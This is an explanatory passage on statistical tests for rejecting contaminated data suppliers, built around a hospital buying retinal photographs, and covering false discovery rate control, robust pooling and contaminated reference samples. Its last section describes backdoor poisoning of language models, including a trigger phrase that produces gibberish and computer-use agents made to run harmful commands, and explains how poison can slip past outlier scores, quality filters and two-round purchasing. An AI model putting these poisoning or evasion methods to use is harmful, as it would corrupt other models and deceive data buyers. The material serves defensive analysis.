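The suppliers' p-values are not independent, because unusually high calibration scores lower all of them at once. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has no guarantee under arbitrary dependence. A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.9 for ten suppliers and 5.2 for 100. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the correction as much more conservative than Benjamini–Hochberg.

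The hospital can avoid that drawback if its p-values have *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS), where the subset is the acceptable suppliers. A condition on the list of p-values is increasing if raising any p-value never makes the condition go from true to false, as with "at least three suppliers have p-values above 0.2". PRDS means that, for every acceptable supplier and every increasing condition, the probability that the condition holds given that supplier's p-value does not fall as that p-value rises.

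For the Storey-type test, there is a direct argument for this. Suppose the receiver fixes its outlier score before it sees any supplier's data. The cut-off then corresponds to one particular calibration score. Given the unknown share of P0 below that score, the suppliers' counts of normal-looking photographs are independent. A high count for one supplier makes it more likely that the share is small, and a small share raises the expected count for every other supplier. Higher counts mean higher p-values, so the p-values tend to rise together.

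Vejling and colleagues state as a theorem that the Storey-type contamination p-values are PRDS, and that the plain Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore controls the FDR across suppliers. One step of their proof assumes that all lists of conformal p-values with the same count are equally likely, which is not true when photographs share a calibration sample. The argument above does not need that step, but it doesn't cover scores from a classifier trained partly on the suppliers' photographs. For those scores, the main evidence of FDR control comes from simulations.

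The theorem also requires the suppliers' batches to be independent, a condition that would not hold if two hospitals resold the same photographs. Vejling and colleagues expect the Quantile, Fisher and Sum versions to be PRDS too but have not proved it. The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration samples, so a hospital with an unlucky sample can have a much higher rate of wrongful rejection than q.

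In the simulations, five of the ten suppliers were exactly at the threshold and q was 0.10, so the theoretical limit on the FDR was 0.05. The highest observed FDR across all four tests and all six image collections was 0.047.

### The adaptive version

Most of their experiments used a different procedure, *Storey's adaptive version*, which tries to recover the power that the plain procedure loses when many suppliers are bad. It estimates the number of acceptable suppliers as

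(number of p-values above γ) / (1 − γ),

and uses this estimate in place of K in the limits. The reasoning is the same as for the Storey estimator, with suppliers in place of photographs. Vejling and colleagues set γ to 0.5.

In the example, only supplier E has a p-value above 0.5, so the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2. At a target of 0.05, the plain procedure rejects no suppliers, but the adaptive one rejects A, B and C. Bates and colleagues use a more cautious formula that adds 1 to the count, which raises the estimate to 4, and the hospital again rejects no suppliers. With so few suppliers, adding 1 can change which ones are rejected.

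The theorem does not cover the adaptive version, and PRDS alone would not justify it. An unlucky calibration sample lowers all the p-values together, so fewer exceed γ. The procedure then underestimates the number of acceptable suppliers and loosens its limits when wrongful rejections are most likely. Bates and colleagues proved that FDR control still holds when each hypothesis concerns a single data point and the p-values are conformal, but nobody has yet shown the same for contamination p-values.

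The simulated false discovery rates (FDRs) were close to the nominal 0.10 but sometimes above it. With a threshold of zero, the Storey-type test had an FDR between 0.106 and 0.116 on the six image collections, and the Quantile version reached 0.122. Each figure comes from 2,000 simulations, so the highest are unlikely to be due to chance. The missing 1 in the formula may explain part of the excess. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, the Storey-type test's FDR stayed below 0.08, because the outliers it misses make it conservative.

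A receiver that wants a firmer guarantee can use the plain procedure or the "minimally adaptive" version described in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, which is valid under PRDS and slightly more powerful. It can also keep Storey's version but lower γ. In the simulations in *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (2007), setting this parameter to the target rate instead of 1/2 made the procedure much more robust to positive dependence and only slightly more conservative.

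### The suppliers that stay on the list

FDR control limits wrongful exclusion, but it does not guarantee that the hospital will catch any contaminated supplier, because a hospital that never excludes a supplier has an FDR of zero.

Vejling and colleagues measured detection separately, as the average share of suppliers above the threshold that the hospital rejects. The table shows results at three thresholds for the earlier simulation of ten suppliers, with contamination factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. These results are for retinal photographs, with 100 reference points, 40 test points per supplier and the adaptive procedure at a nominal rate of 0.10.

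| Test | π_th = 0 | π_th = 0.1 | π_th = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storey | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Quantile | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Fisher | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Sum | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Even with a detection rate of 0.70, more than half of the suppliers that the hospital keeps are over its limit, because most suppliers in this simulation are bad. At a threshold of 0.2, about eight of the ten are over the limit on average. The Storey-type test misses roughly 2.4 of these, so the hospital keeps them along with about two acceptable suppliers. Many of the missed suppliers are probably only just over the limit.

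When the score separates outliers less well, detection falls further. On handwritten letters, the Storey-type test caught 70 percent of over-threshold suppliers at a threshold of zero but only 19 percent at 0.2. Its FDR in the matching simulation was 0.01, so a very low rate of wrongful exclusion can be a sign that the test rejects few suppliers.

### Buying in two rounds

The hospital runs the test to decide where to buy more data. Vejling and colleagues propose that every supplier first send a small batch, 40 photographs in the main experiments. The hospital tests these batches and buys another 40 photographs from each supplier it does not reject. This procedure makes sense only if a supplier's second batch comes from the same mixture as its first.

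Before training, the hospital can also remove individual photographs that look like outliers by applying the adaptive procedure to the conformal p-values of all the photographs it has received. It then trains its model on the remaining photographs and its own 100.

If the hospital skips this filter, the first-round photographs from rejected suppliers stay in the training set. Rejecting a supplier then only cuts its contribution from 80 photographs to 40. The experiments without the filter therefore give little evidence of what would happen if the hospital discarded all of a bad supplier's data.

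Vejling and colleagues compared the procedure with four baselines:

- **No sharing:** the hospital trains only on its own photographs.
- **Random choice:** it picks a number of suppliers at random for the second round and uses everything they send.
- **Known suppliers:** it knows every supplier's true contamination factor, buys from those below the threshold and uses everything it receives.
- **Known photographs:** it also knows which photographs are outliers and trains only on the inliers.

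The last two are impossible in practice, but they show how much a perfect test could gain.

### Does exclusion improve the model?

The gain was largest for wrong labels on handwritten digits. When the hospital kept about six of the ten suppliers, choosing them with the tests gave up to 3 percentage points more accuracy than choosing at random. On retinal photographs the gain was just under 1 point. Filtering individual photographs raised the retinal results to the known-photographs baseline, but it did not do so for wrong labels, where the outliers were harder to detect.

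These comparisons cover many combinations of threshold and significance level, but a real hospital would have to pick one. In another experiment, Vejling and colleagues chose each method's settings based on accuracy on the receiver's held-back data. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over 500 simulations.

| Data | No sharing | Random choice | Storey-type test | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
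| Retinal photographs | 47.8 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Digits with wrong labels | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| Handwritten letters | 77.7 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Blood cells | 69.5 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Retinal tomography scans | 59.5 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Noisy digits | 90.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

In the first two rows, data from randomly chosen suppliers barely improved on the receiver's own, and selection helped a little. The 0.6-point retinal gain is too large to be chance over 500 simulations. But accuracy varied by about 3 points between simulations, so a single hospital would probably not notice the gain.

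According to the paper, the runs in the wrong-label row used a classifier score that ignores the label, and in the earlier comparison that score did no better than guessing at finding wrong labels. The gain in this row may therefore have come from choosing the settings by accuracy. Choosing the significance level this way also gives up the FDR guarantee.

In the other rows, nearly all the improvement came from having more data. A model can still learn to recognize digits from noisy images with correct labels, so excluding the suppliers that send them gains almost nothing. On blood cells, the test did 0.7 points worse than random choice. In such cases, the settings that give the best accuracy often keep every supplier, and the remaining reason to exclude any is the price of the data, which this experiment left out.

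Vejling and colleagues also ran larger experiments, with ten classes, 550 reference points, and 100 suppliers for digits and letters. The advantage over random choice was generally greater than in the small experiments, but it was smaller for photographs of animals and vehicles with altered brightness. That experiment used 50 suppliers, and the altered pictures were again useful for training.

### Learning with bad suppliers in the pool

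A group of hospitals could use a learning method that works even if some members send bad data, instead of deciding whom to exclude. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, calculated how much extra data this takes. In his model, each of n suppliers has its own kind of data, but the same unknown rule gives the correct label everywhere. At most a fraction η of the suppliers are adversarial and may send anything. The goal is an accurate classifier for each honest supplier.

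Qiao measures the cost as an *overhead*, the total amount of data needed divided by the amount needed to learn from one honest supplier alone. Learning separately for each supplier has an overhead of about n. If everyone is honest, a method by Blum and colleagues reduces this to the order of ln n. With adversaries, Qiao's method achieves an overhead of order

ηn + ln n,

as long as n is at most proportional to the complexity of the set of possible classifiers. For 100 suppliers of whom five are adversarial, the two terms are 5 and 4.6. Ignoring constant factors, the group needs about ten times as much data as one supplier would, instead of 100 times.

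In each round, the method looks for a group of at least nine-tenths of the remaining suppliers whose data all fit a single classifier. That classifier is accurate for at least half of the remaining suppliers, and the method uses fresh data to find out which ones. It assigns them the classifier, removes them, and repeats the process with the rest. Once adversaries could make up more than a tenth of the remaining suppliers, it learns a separate classifier for each remaining supplier.

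No method can avoid the ηn term. Suppose only one honest supplier has informative data, and each adversary imitates it but labels the data by its own rule. The learner can't tell which of these suppliers is honest, so it has to collect enough data to learn from each of them.

The method's main weakness is computing time. With 100 suppliers, it has about 19 trillion groups of 90 or more to search. Qiao conjectures that any fast method needs almost as much data as learning separately, unless the number of adversaries is very small.

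Qiao also proved that no method can guarantee one shared classifier that is accurate for all honest suppliers. For example, if only two hospitals have photographs of a rare condition and grade them in opposite ways, the data can't show which hospital is honest. The receiver in a contamination test has an easier task because it needs a model only for its own patients and has reference data it trusts.

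Learning becomes easier if all honest suppliers draw from the same distribution. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) showed that a learner can then approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than half the suppliers are corrupted. Their method excludes suppliers by comparing them with one another instead of with a reference sample. It measures the distance between two suppliers as the largest difference in any candidate model's average error on their two datasets. The learner keeps a supplier if it is close to at least half of the others. A corrupted supplier may pass, but only if its data would do little harm to the model.

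With k honest suppliers, m points from each supplier and a corrupted share α, the error above the best possible is typically of order

1/√(km) + α/√m,

ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten hospitals with 40 photographs each, two of them corrupted, this is 0.056 + 0.032 = 0.088, compared with 0.158 for one honest hospital alone. The constants are too large for these numbers to predict real error rates, but they show why honest hospitals can gain from pooling data even with some bad ones among them. Simply merging all the data does not give this protection, however much data there is. Adding more suppliers does not remove the effect of corruption either if α stays the same, so each supplier must send more data.

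Requiring most suppliers to be good is a serious limitation. In the simulated purchases by Vejling and colleagues, about nine suppliers in ten exceeded a threshold of 0.1. If most suppliers have the wrong camera, comparing suppliers with one another could lead the hospital to keep those suppliers and drop the rest.

*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) shows that methods that score each supplier and drop the worst can leave more error than necessary. The paper considers estimating the mean of normally distributed data in d dimensions, with n points per supplier and an adversarial share ε. For any such method, some attack causes an error of order ε√(d/n). The theoretical minimum for the error due to contamination is of order ε/√n, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or 10 when d = 100.

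The gap arises because chance typically puts an honest supplier's average about √(d/n) away from the true one. Adversaries can shift their data by a similar distance without getting worse scores, and if they all shift in the same direction, their errors add up. Tian and colleagues come close to the minimum with *filtering*, which finds directions in which the suppliers' results vary too much and reduces the influence of the suppliers responsible. A contamination test with a fixed outlier score also judges each supplier by a single number, so it could miss this kind of coordination.

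For language models, *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every supplier but learning only what they agree on. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each supplier's dataset. The copies then write new training answers together, and a fresh model learns from those answers. In the simplest version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one supplier's data trains its copy to recommend a product, the other copies give that recommendation a low probability, so it rarely appears in the new answers.

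In one experiment, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. The combined method kept the jokes and suppressed the opening words. In another experiment, the method reduced unsafe medical advice while keeping the model's ability to classify users' requests.

The method assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. If every supplier's data contain the same flaw, the copies will agree on it and the final model will learn it. A receiver can detect such a flaw only by comparing the suppliers' data with data from outside the group, such as its own reference sample.

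## What if the receiver's reference data are contaminated or unrepresentative?

Every comparison so far has used the hospital's own 100 photographs as if they were a faultless sample from P0. But a few may come from a borrowed camera or carry a wrong grade, and the sample as a whole may not represent the patients the model is for. Outliers in the reference sample usually make the test too lenient, while a sample that is too clean or too narrow makes it too strict, so good suppliers fail.

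### The same outliers on both sides

Suppose that a fraction ε of the reference photographs come from P_k, the distribution of the supplier's outliers. The hospital then compares the supplier with

R = (1 − ε) P0 + ε P_k

instead of with P0. Solving this for P0 and substituting the result into the supplier's mixture, (1 − π) P0 + π P_k, gives

[(1 − π)/(1 − ε)] R + [(π − ε)/(1 − ε)] P_k.

The supplier's apparent contamination factor is therefore (π − ε)/(1 − ε) when π ≥ ε. If 5 percent of the reference photographs are outliers, a supplier with π = 0.15 appears to have a factor of about 0.105.

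| True contamination factor π | Apparent, ε = 0.02 | Apparent, ε = 0.05 | Apparent, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The loss is greatest near the threshold. In effect, the hospital has raised its threshold from π_th to π_th + ε(1 − π_th), which is 0.145 when π_th = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

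Outliers in the calibration sample can weaken the test that counts normal-looking photographs. Suppose they make up 5 percent of a very large sample, and every outlier scores below every inlier. Outliers then make up half of the lowest tenth of the calibration scores, so the cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to a lower score, and only 5.3 percent of inliers fall below it instead of 10 percent. On average, 32.2 of the 40 photographs from a supplier with π = 0.15 now count as normal-looking, up from 30.6. The test uses 32.4 as the average for a supplier at the threshold, so the chance of rejecting this supplier falls from 13 percent to about 4 percent.

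If ε is larger than the cut-off, the test loses even more power. With ε = 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.1, outliers fill the lowest tenth of the calibration scores, and the other half of the outliers look normal. A supplier with π = 0.4 then has an apparent factor of 0.25, but its Storey estimate is only 0.11. Outliers among the 60 fitting photographs weaken the test further, because a score fitted to some of the other camera's photographs tends to rate that camera's photographs as less unusual.

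The hospital can't find ε from its reference sample alone. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) shows that one contaminated distribution can be written as a mixture with different contamination proportions, and the data don't favour any of them. Two samples with different proportions can be more informative. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) studies how to recover unknown sources from several samples that mix them. For two sources, the key condition is that neither source contains a share of the other. The hospital would then calculate the largest share of the supplier's distribution that R could account for, 0.85/0.95, and the largest share of R that the supplier's distribution could account for, 0.05/0.15. Together, these limits give ε = 0.05 and π = 0.15. But the second limit would rest on about two outliers among 40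 calibration photographs and six among the supplier's 40, so the estimate would be very rough.

### A different kind of outlier in the reference sample

If the reference outliers have wrong grades but the supplier's outliers come from another camera, the formula above no longer applies. The effect on the test then depends on where the reference outliers fall in the ranking.

If the wrongly graded photographs score low, they lower the cut-off, as photographs from the other camera would, and the test becomes too lenient. But the score was fitted without photographs from the other camera, so it should still give that camera's photographs low scores. If the score ignores grades, the wrongly graded photographs score like any others and don't affect the test.

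Reference outliers harm suppliers when they score higher than ordinary photographs, as the noisy digits usually did with the autoencoder. If 5 percent of the reference sample scores above all the inliers, the lowest tenth of the calibration scores contains 10.5 percent of P0 instead of 10 percent. This hardly matters with 40 photographs, but with 4,000, a test at the 5 percent level would reject a supplier exactly at the threshold about 19 percent of the time if the score detects all of the supplier's outliers.

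### Why a dirty reference sample usually protects suppliers

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the simpler problem of deciding whether a single point is an outlier. Their calibration sample contains n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers, and the test flags a new point if its conformal p-value is at most α. Let h be the expected share of the calibration outliers that score below the resulting cut-off. They proved that the probability of flagging an inlier is at most

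α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] (h − α).

The test is therefore conservative whenever h exceeds α, which only requires the score to catch these outliers more often than guessing would. Suppose two of the hospital's 40 calibration photographs are outliers and score lowest. An ordinary photograph then has a p-value of 0.1 or less only if it ranks among the lowest two of 39 inliers, including itself, which has probability 0.051. With a clean calibration sample, the probability was 0.098.

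The authors expect h to exceed α when the score is reasonably accurate and nobody has designed the outliers to defeat it. In their experiments on nine datasets, the error rate stayed below its target even though they contaminated both the fitting and the calibration data. This is reassuring because Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, warn that the usual argument can fail if the data used to train the score are contaminated.

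A bound for one photograph is not enough to test the contaminated fraction, because all the photographs in a batch share a calibration sample. The proof that Araz and Spannowsky sketch is more useful here. If each outlier in the calibration sample were replaced with an inlier that scores at least as high, no supplier photograph would get a higher p-value than before. The dirty sample therefore either raised each photograph's p-value or left it unchanged. When these p-values rise, more photographs look normal, and the contamination p-value rises too.

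An acceptable supplier thus keeps at least the protection it was promised, but the receiver's test loses power. This extension to the contaminated fraction is a short deduction, not a published theorem. It assumes that the hospital fixed the score in advance and that, for any score level, outliers are at least as likely as inliers to fall below it. The loss of power can be large. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, contaminating 5 percent of the reference sample lowered a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

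### Cleaning the reference sample

Deleting the lowest-scoring reference photographs, the obvious remedy, also deletes genuine inliers. Suppose a hospital with a clean reference sample discards the lowest-scoring tenth as a precaution. The discarded photographs and the lowest tenth of the remainder together cover 19 percent of P0, so a clean supplier would appear to have a contamination factor of 0.1. A supplier whose true factor is 0.1 would fail the test with 40 photographs about 27 percent of the time, instead of 3 percent.

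Bashari and colleagues propose *Label-Trim*, which uses a limited budget of expert labels. An expert labels the m calibration points that look most unusual, and the receiver removes only those confirmed as outliers. If m is at most α(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration sample, the probability of flagging an inlier exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), provided that any remaining outliers still tend to score as unusual.

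They tested this with 50 labels on six image datasets. The inliers were always everyday pictures from CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from other collections, such as house numbers or textures. The table gives averages for a target error rate of 1 percent, with power relative to the uncleaned sample.

| Method | Error rate, 1% outliers in reference | Error rate, 5% outliers | Relative power, 1% outliers | Relative power, 5% outliers |
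|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.008 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deleting the most unusual points | 0.017 | 0.036 | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Removing every outlier (infeasible) | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Label-Trim recovered most of the lost power. Simple deletion appears more powerful only because it breaks the error guarantee. Using the 50 labels on a random subset and keeping only its inliers gave no power, because no p-value can be as low as 0.01 with at most 50 calibration points.

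For a test of the contaminated fraction, removing confirmed outliers should likewise bring the effective threshold back toward π_th. The guarantee does not extend to this test, though, because it covers one point at a time, and a small excess in the error for each photograph can add up over a batch. The hospital has only 40 calibration photographs, so it would be easier to have a specialist check all of them, along with the camera records. If the specialist finds every outlier, the remaining photographs are a clean sample and the original theory applies.

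### Honest suppliers that differ

Even an uncontaminated reference sample represents only the receiver's conditions. In the tomography experiment by Vejling and colleagues, the inliers came from the University of California San Diego and the outliers were genuine scans from Noor Eye Hospital. The autoencoder separated the two well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. A supplier that sent only Noor scans would have a contamination factor of 1 and would almost certainly fail the test, even though the contaminated scans were nearly as useful for training as the clean ones. Vejling and colleagues acknowledge that a lower contamination factor does not always mean a better model.

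The test can't distinguish sabotage from an honest difference, because it uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose two hospitals each send 40 photographs. In one set, 12 come from a second camera, and in the other, 12 are fabricated. If the scores have the same ranks in both sets, both hospitals get the same p-value. A rejection gives the receiver a reason to ask about equipment, patients and grading, but is not evidence of misconduct.

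The suppliers least like the receiver are the most likely to be wrongly excluded. For a large city hospital with new cameras, these might be rural clinics with older equipment, hospitals with younger or sicker patients, or hospitals in countries with a different grading convention. Error control does not protect them, because a clinic with different patients can score far above the threshold without having made any mistake. If the model will later serve such patients, excluding these suppliers also removes the data it needs most. The hospital can prevent this by collecting reference photographs from everywhere it will use the model, so that P0 includes all those places.

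A sender's data can fail the test just because its mix of patients differs from the receiver's. Suppose 80 percent of the receiver's photographs show healthy eyes and 20 percent diseased ones, while a specialist clinic has the opposite proportions but uses the same camera and grades in the same way. At most a quarter of the clinic's photographs can be a sample from P0, because the clinic has too few healthy eyes for a larger share. The other three-quarters, all of them diseased, count as outliers. Their effect on the test depends on the score. If the score flags 5 percent of healthy eyes and 30 percent of diseased ones as odd, it flags 10 percent of the receiver's photographs and 25 percent of the clinic's. The clinic's Storey estimate is then 0.17, and with 40 photographs it fails the test about 18 percent of the time.

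### Comparing like with like

The receiver can fix this problem by calibrating each grade separately, so that photographs of diseased eyes are ranked only against other photographs of diseased eyes. Statisticians call this *Mondrian calibration*. The class-wise scores described earlier are only a partial fix, because they fit a separate score for each grade but still rank every photograph against the whole calibration sample.

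Araz and Spannowsky compared pooled and separate calibration on simulated data in six groups. With a pooled calibration sample, the average p-value of ordinary points ranged from 0.33 in one group to 0.66 in another, although the p-values looked valid overall. When each group was calibrated separately, the average stayed at 0.5 in every group. The receiver must define the groups before looking at the results.

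This method works poorly when the groups are small. Forty calibration photographs spread over five grades leave about eight per grade, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/9, or 0.11. At a cut-off of 0.1, no photograph could look odd. The receiver would need a higher cut-off or more reference data. It would also need a new null distribution for the count, because the formula from Vejling and colleagues is based on a single calibration sample.

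*Weighting* keeps the sample together but gives more influence to the calibration photographs that best represent the supplier's ordinary patients. Let w(x) be how much more common a photograph x is among the supplier's inliers than in the reference sample. The weighted p-value for outlier tests, which *ConfHit* (2026) credits to Jin and Candès, is

p = [w(x) + total weight of calibration photographs that score no higher than x] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration photographs].

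In the clinic example, a diseased eye has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a healthy one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) describes the loss of information with an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 32 healthy and eight diseased calibration photographs, this is about 12 rather than 40, so most of the information is lost. The paper cautions that the figure is only a rough diagnostic because it ignores where in the ranking the large weights fall.

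Weighting can work well when the weights are right. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a shift that made a test designed to flag 5 percent of ordinary points flag about 10 percent, and weighting lowered the rate to about 4.5 percent. On simulated particle collisions, weighting removed a false signal of about 46 standard deviations caused entirely by a mismatch between the reference and test regions.

If the receiver has no photographs of children, weighting cannot show what an ordinary child's retina looks like. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, also stress that weighting assumes that what counts as normal stays the same. It can correct for an older group of patients, but not for a clinic that grades the same picture differently. *WATCH* (2025) proposes monitoring weighted p-values for extreme results. These would suggest that either the weights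 are poor or the relation between pictures and labels has changed, but would not show which.

Estimated weights also weaken the guarantees. For flagging individual points, Hennhöfer and Preisach report a bound by Jin and Candès on the false discovery rate, which rises from 0.10 to about 0.22 if the estimated weights may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5. This bound applies to a selection procedure designed for weighted p-values. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate in finite samples here, because weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence it relies on. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) nevertheless found that Benjamini–Hochberg was sometimes more powerful than the paper's own method in simulations with shifted data.

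The weights should describe how the supplier's *inliers* differ from the reference sample, but the receiver sees only a mixture of inliers and possible contamination. Araz and Spannowsky warn that weights learned from the data under test can absorb part of a real signal. At the extreme, weights that match the reference sample to everything the supplier sent would make any contamination look normal. The hospital therefore has to choose which features may differ, such as age or disease severity, and estimate the weights from those features alone.

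*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) uses such features to make outlier detection stricter. Its localised p-values can flag a point that is ordinary overall but unusual given its other characteristics, such as severe damage in the eye of a very young patient.

### Photographs that arrive in runs

Neither weighting for patient mix nor grouping by grade helps when photographs depend on one another. Suppose a supplier sends four photographs of each of ten patients, and each patient's four look either all normal or all odd. The batch holds only ten independent pieces of evidence. A supplier at the threshold would send 27 or fewer normal-looking photographs with probability 0.10, instead of the nominal 0.03. The hospital can avoid this by asking for one photograph per patient, chosen at random over a long period.

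Data that arrive as a continuous stream need a different kind of test. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe *conformal martingales*, which keep a running score that starts at 1. Each new p-value multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 if the stream still behaves like the reference data. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of a change. The test would alert the hospital if a supplier replaced its camera halfway through a contract. Like other zero-tolerance tests, though, it can eventually react to a small, steady share of outliers that the hospital would accept.

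## Can a poisoner pass the test?

A supplier can pass the test with poisoned data, sometimes with little effort. It can keep the poison below the tolerated fraction, give the poison a normal outlier score, send a clean sample before a poisoned delivery, or exploit what it knows about the test.

### Poison below the tolerated fraction

With a threshold of 0.1, a supplier can poison one photograph in 20 and still count as acceptable. The test is working as designed, because the supplier's contamination factor is within the limit. This matters if an attack needs no more poison than the threshold allows.

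Many attacks aim to plant a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular signal, the *trigger*, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. The study was by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

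"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments on 72 language models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it. A simple backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. A threshold that tolerates 10 percent contamination is about 60,000 times higher.

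The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic later training, though further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

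Later studies suggest that no single number of poisoned documents is enough for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer run a harmful command, and measured the result after a full course of later training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size tested, up to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The exact figures are unreliable, because these were single training runs and 50,000 documents did no better. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, which is still only a hundredth of a 10 percent threshold, the rate for the largest model was between 10 and 93 percent, depending on the trigger.

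*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that in fine-tuning the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 23 examples were enough for one small model and 15 or fewer for a larger one. *ToxScreen* (2026) reported uneven results across model sizes, with one kind of backdoor working at 8 and 12 billion parameters but not at 7 or 70 billion. A receiver therefore can't treat 250 as a safe limit or as a reliable estimate of what an attacker needs.

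Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They solved a simplified model in which a single artificial neuron separates two groups of points, and an attacker adds a trigger to some points in one group and changes their labels. If the neuron cannot adapt its internal features to the data, cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The model does not show that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because the trigger must still get stronger as the fraction shrinks, but it shows how learning features makes small fractions more dangerous. In the same model, the loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction, so a hospital that sets its threshold by accuracy on held-back photographs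 would see almost no effect from a small amount of poison.

General damage to a model, unlike a backdoor, depends on the fraction of the training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted text and found that the loss of quality grew as a power of this fraction. Limiting the fraction therefore makes sense as a guard against careless suppliers but not against backdoors.

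Testing each supplier separately helps when the whole dataset is small. If one of ten equal suppliers has to poison 1 percent of the combined data, it must poison 10 percent of its own, which is at the hospital's threshold. This advantage disappears if the attacker controls several suppliers, or if 250 poisoned items among millions are enough for an attack.

### Poison that looks normal to the score

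The test gains power only if the outlier score catches enough of the outliers, and a poisoner chooses the outliers. Poison can even make a batch look cleaner than a clean one, as the noisy digits did with the autoencoder. Suppose 30 percent of a supplier's photographs are poisoned and all of these score above the cut-off. The expected share of normal-looking photographs is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a supplier that sends only inliers. The hospital could treat an unusually high count of normal-looking photographs as a warning sign. In a batch of 4,000, the poisoned supplier would send about 3,720 of them instead of 3,600, a difference of six standard deviations. In a batch of 40, the difference is about one photograph, which is too small to notice. The check also fails if the poison's scores are spread like those of ordinary photographs.

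Filters that remove poor-quality text from web data have a similar weakness. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the insertion of short texts into the comment sections of archived web pages, then ran the pages through standard filters for language-model training data. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most pages, whether poisoned or not. They kept 5.5 percent of the pages with planted comments and 7.2 percent of those with natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

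Graf and colleagues also studied the effect of having a language model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed the signal from less natural kinds of poison, such as the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but it preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change what a model believes. A false claim in ordinary prose is part of the text's meaning, so a faithful rewrite keeps it.

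### A clean sample followed by a poisoned delivery

When the hospital buys in two rounds, it tests the first batch and assumes that the second comes from the same mixture. Only a dishonest supplier has a reason to change the mixture between rounds. A larger first batch or a better score can't solve this problem, because the data the hospital tests are not the data it will train on.

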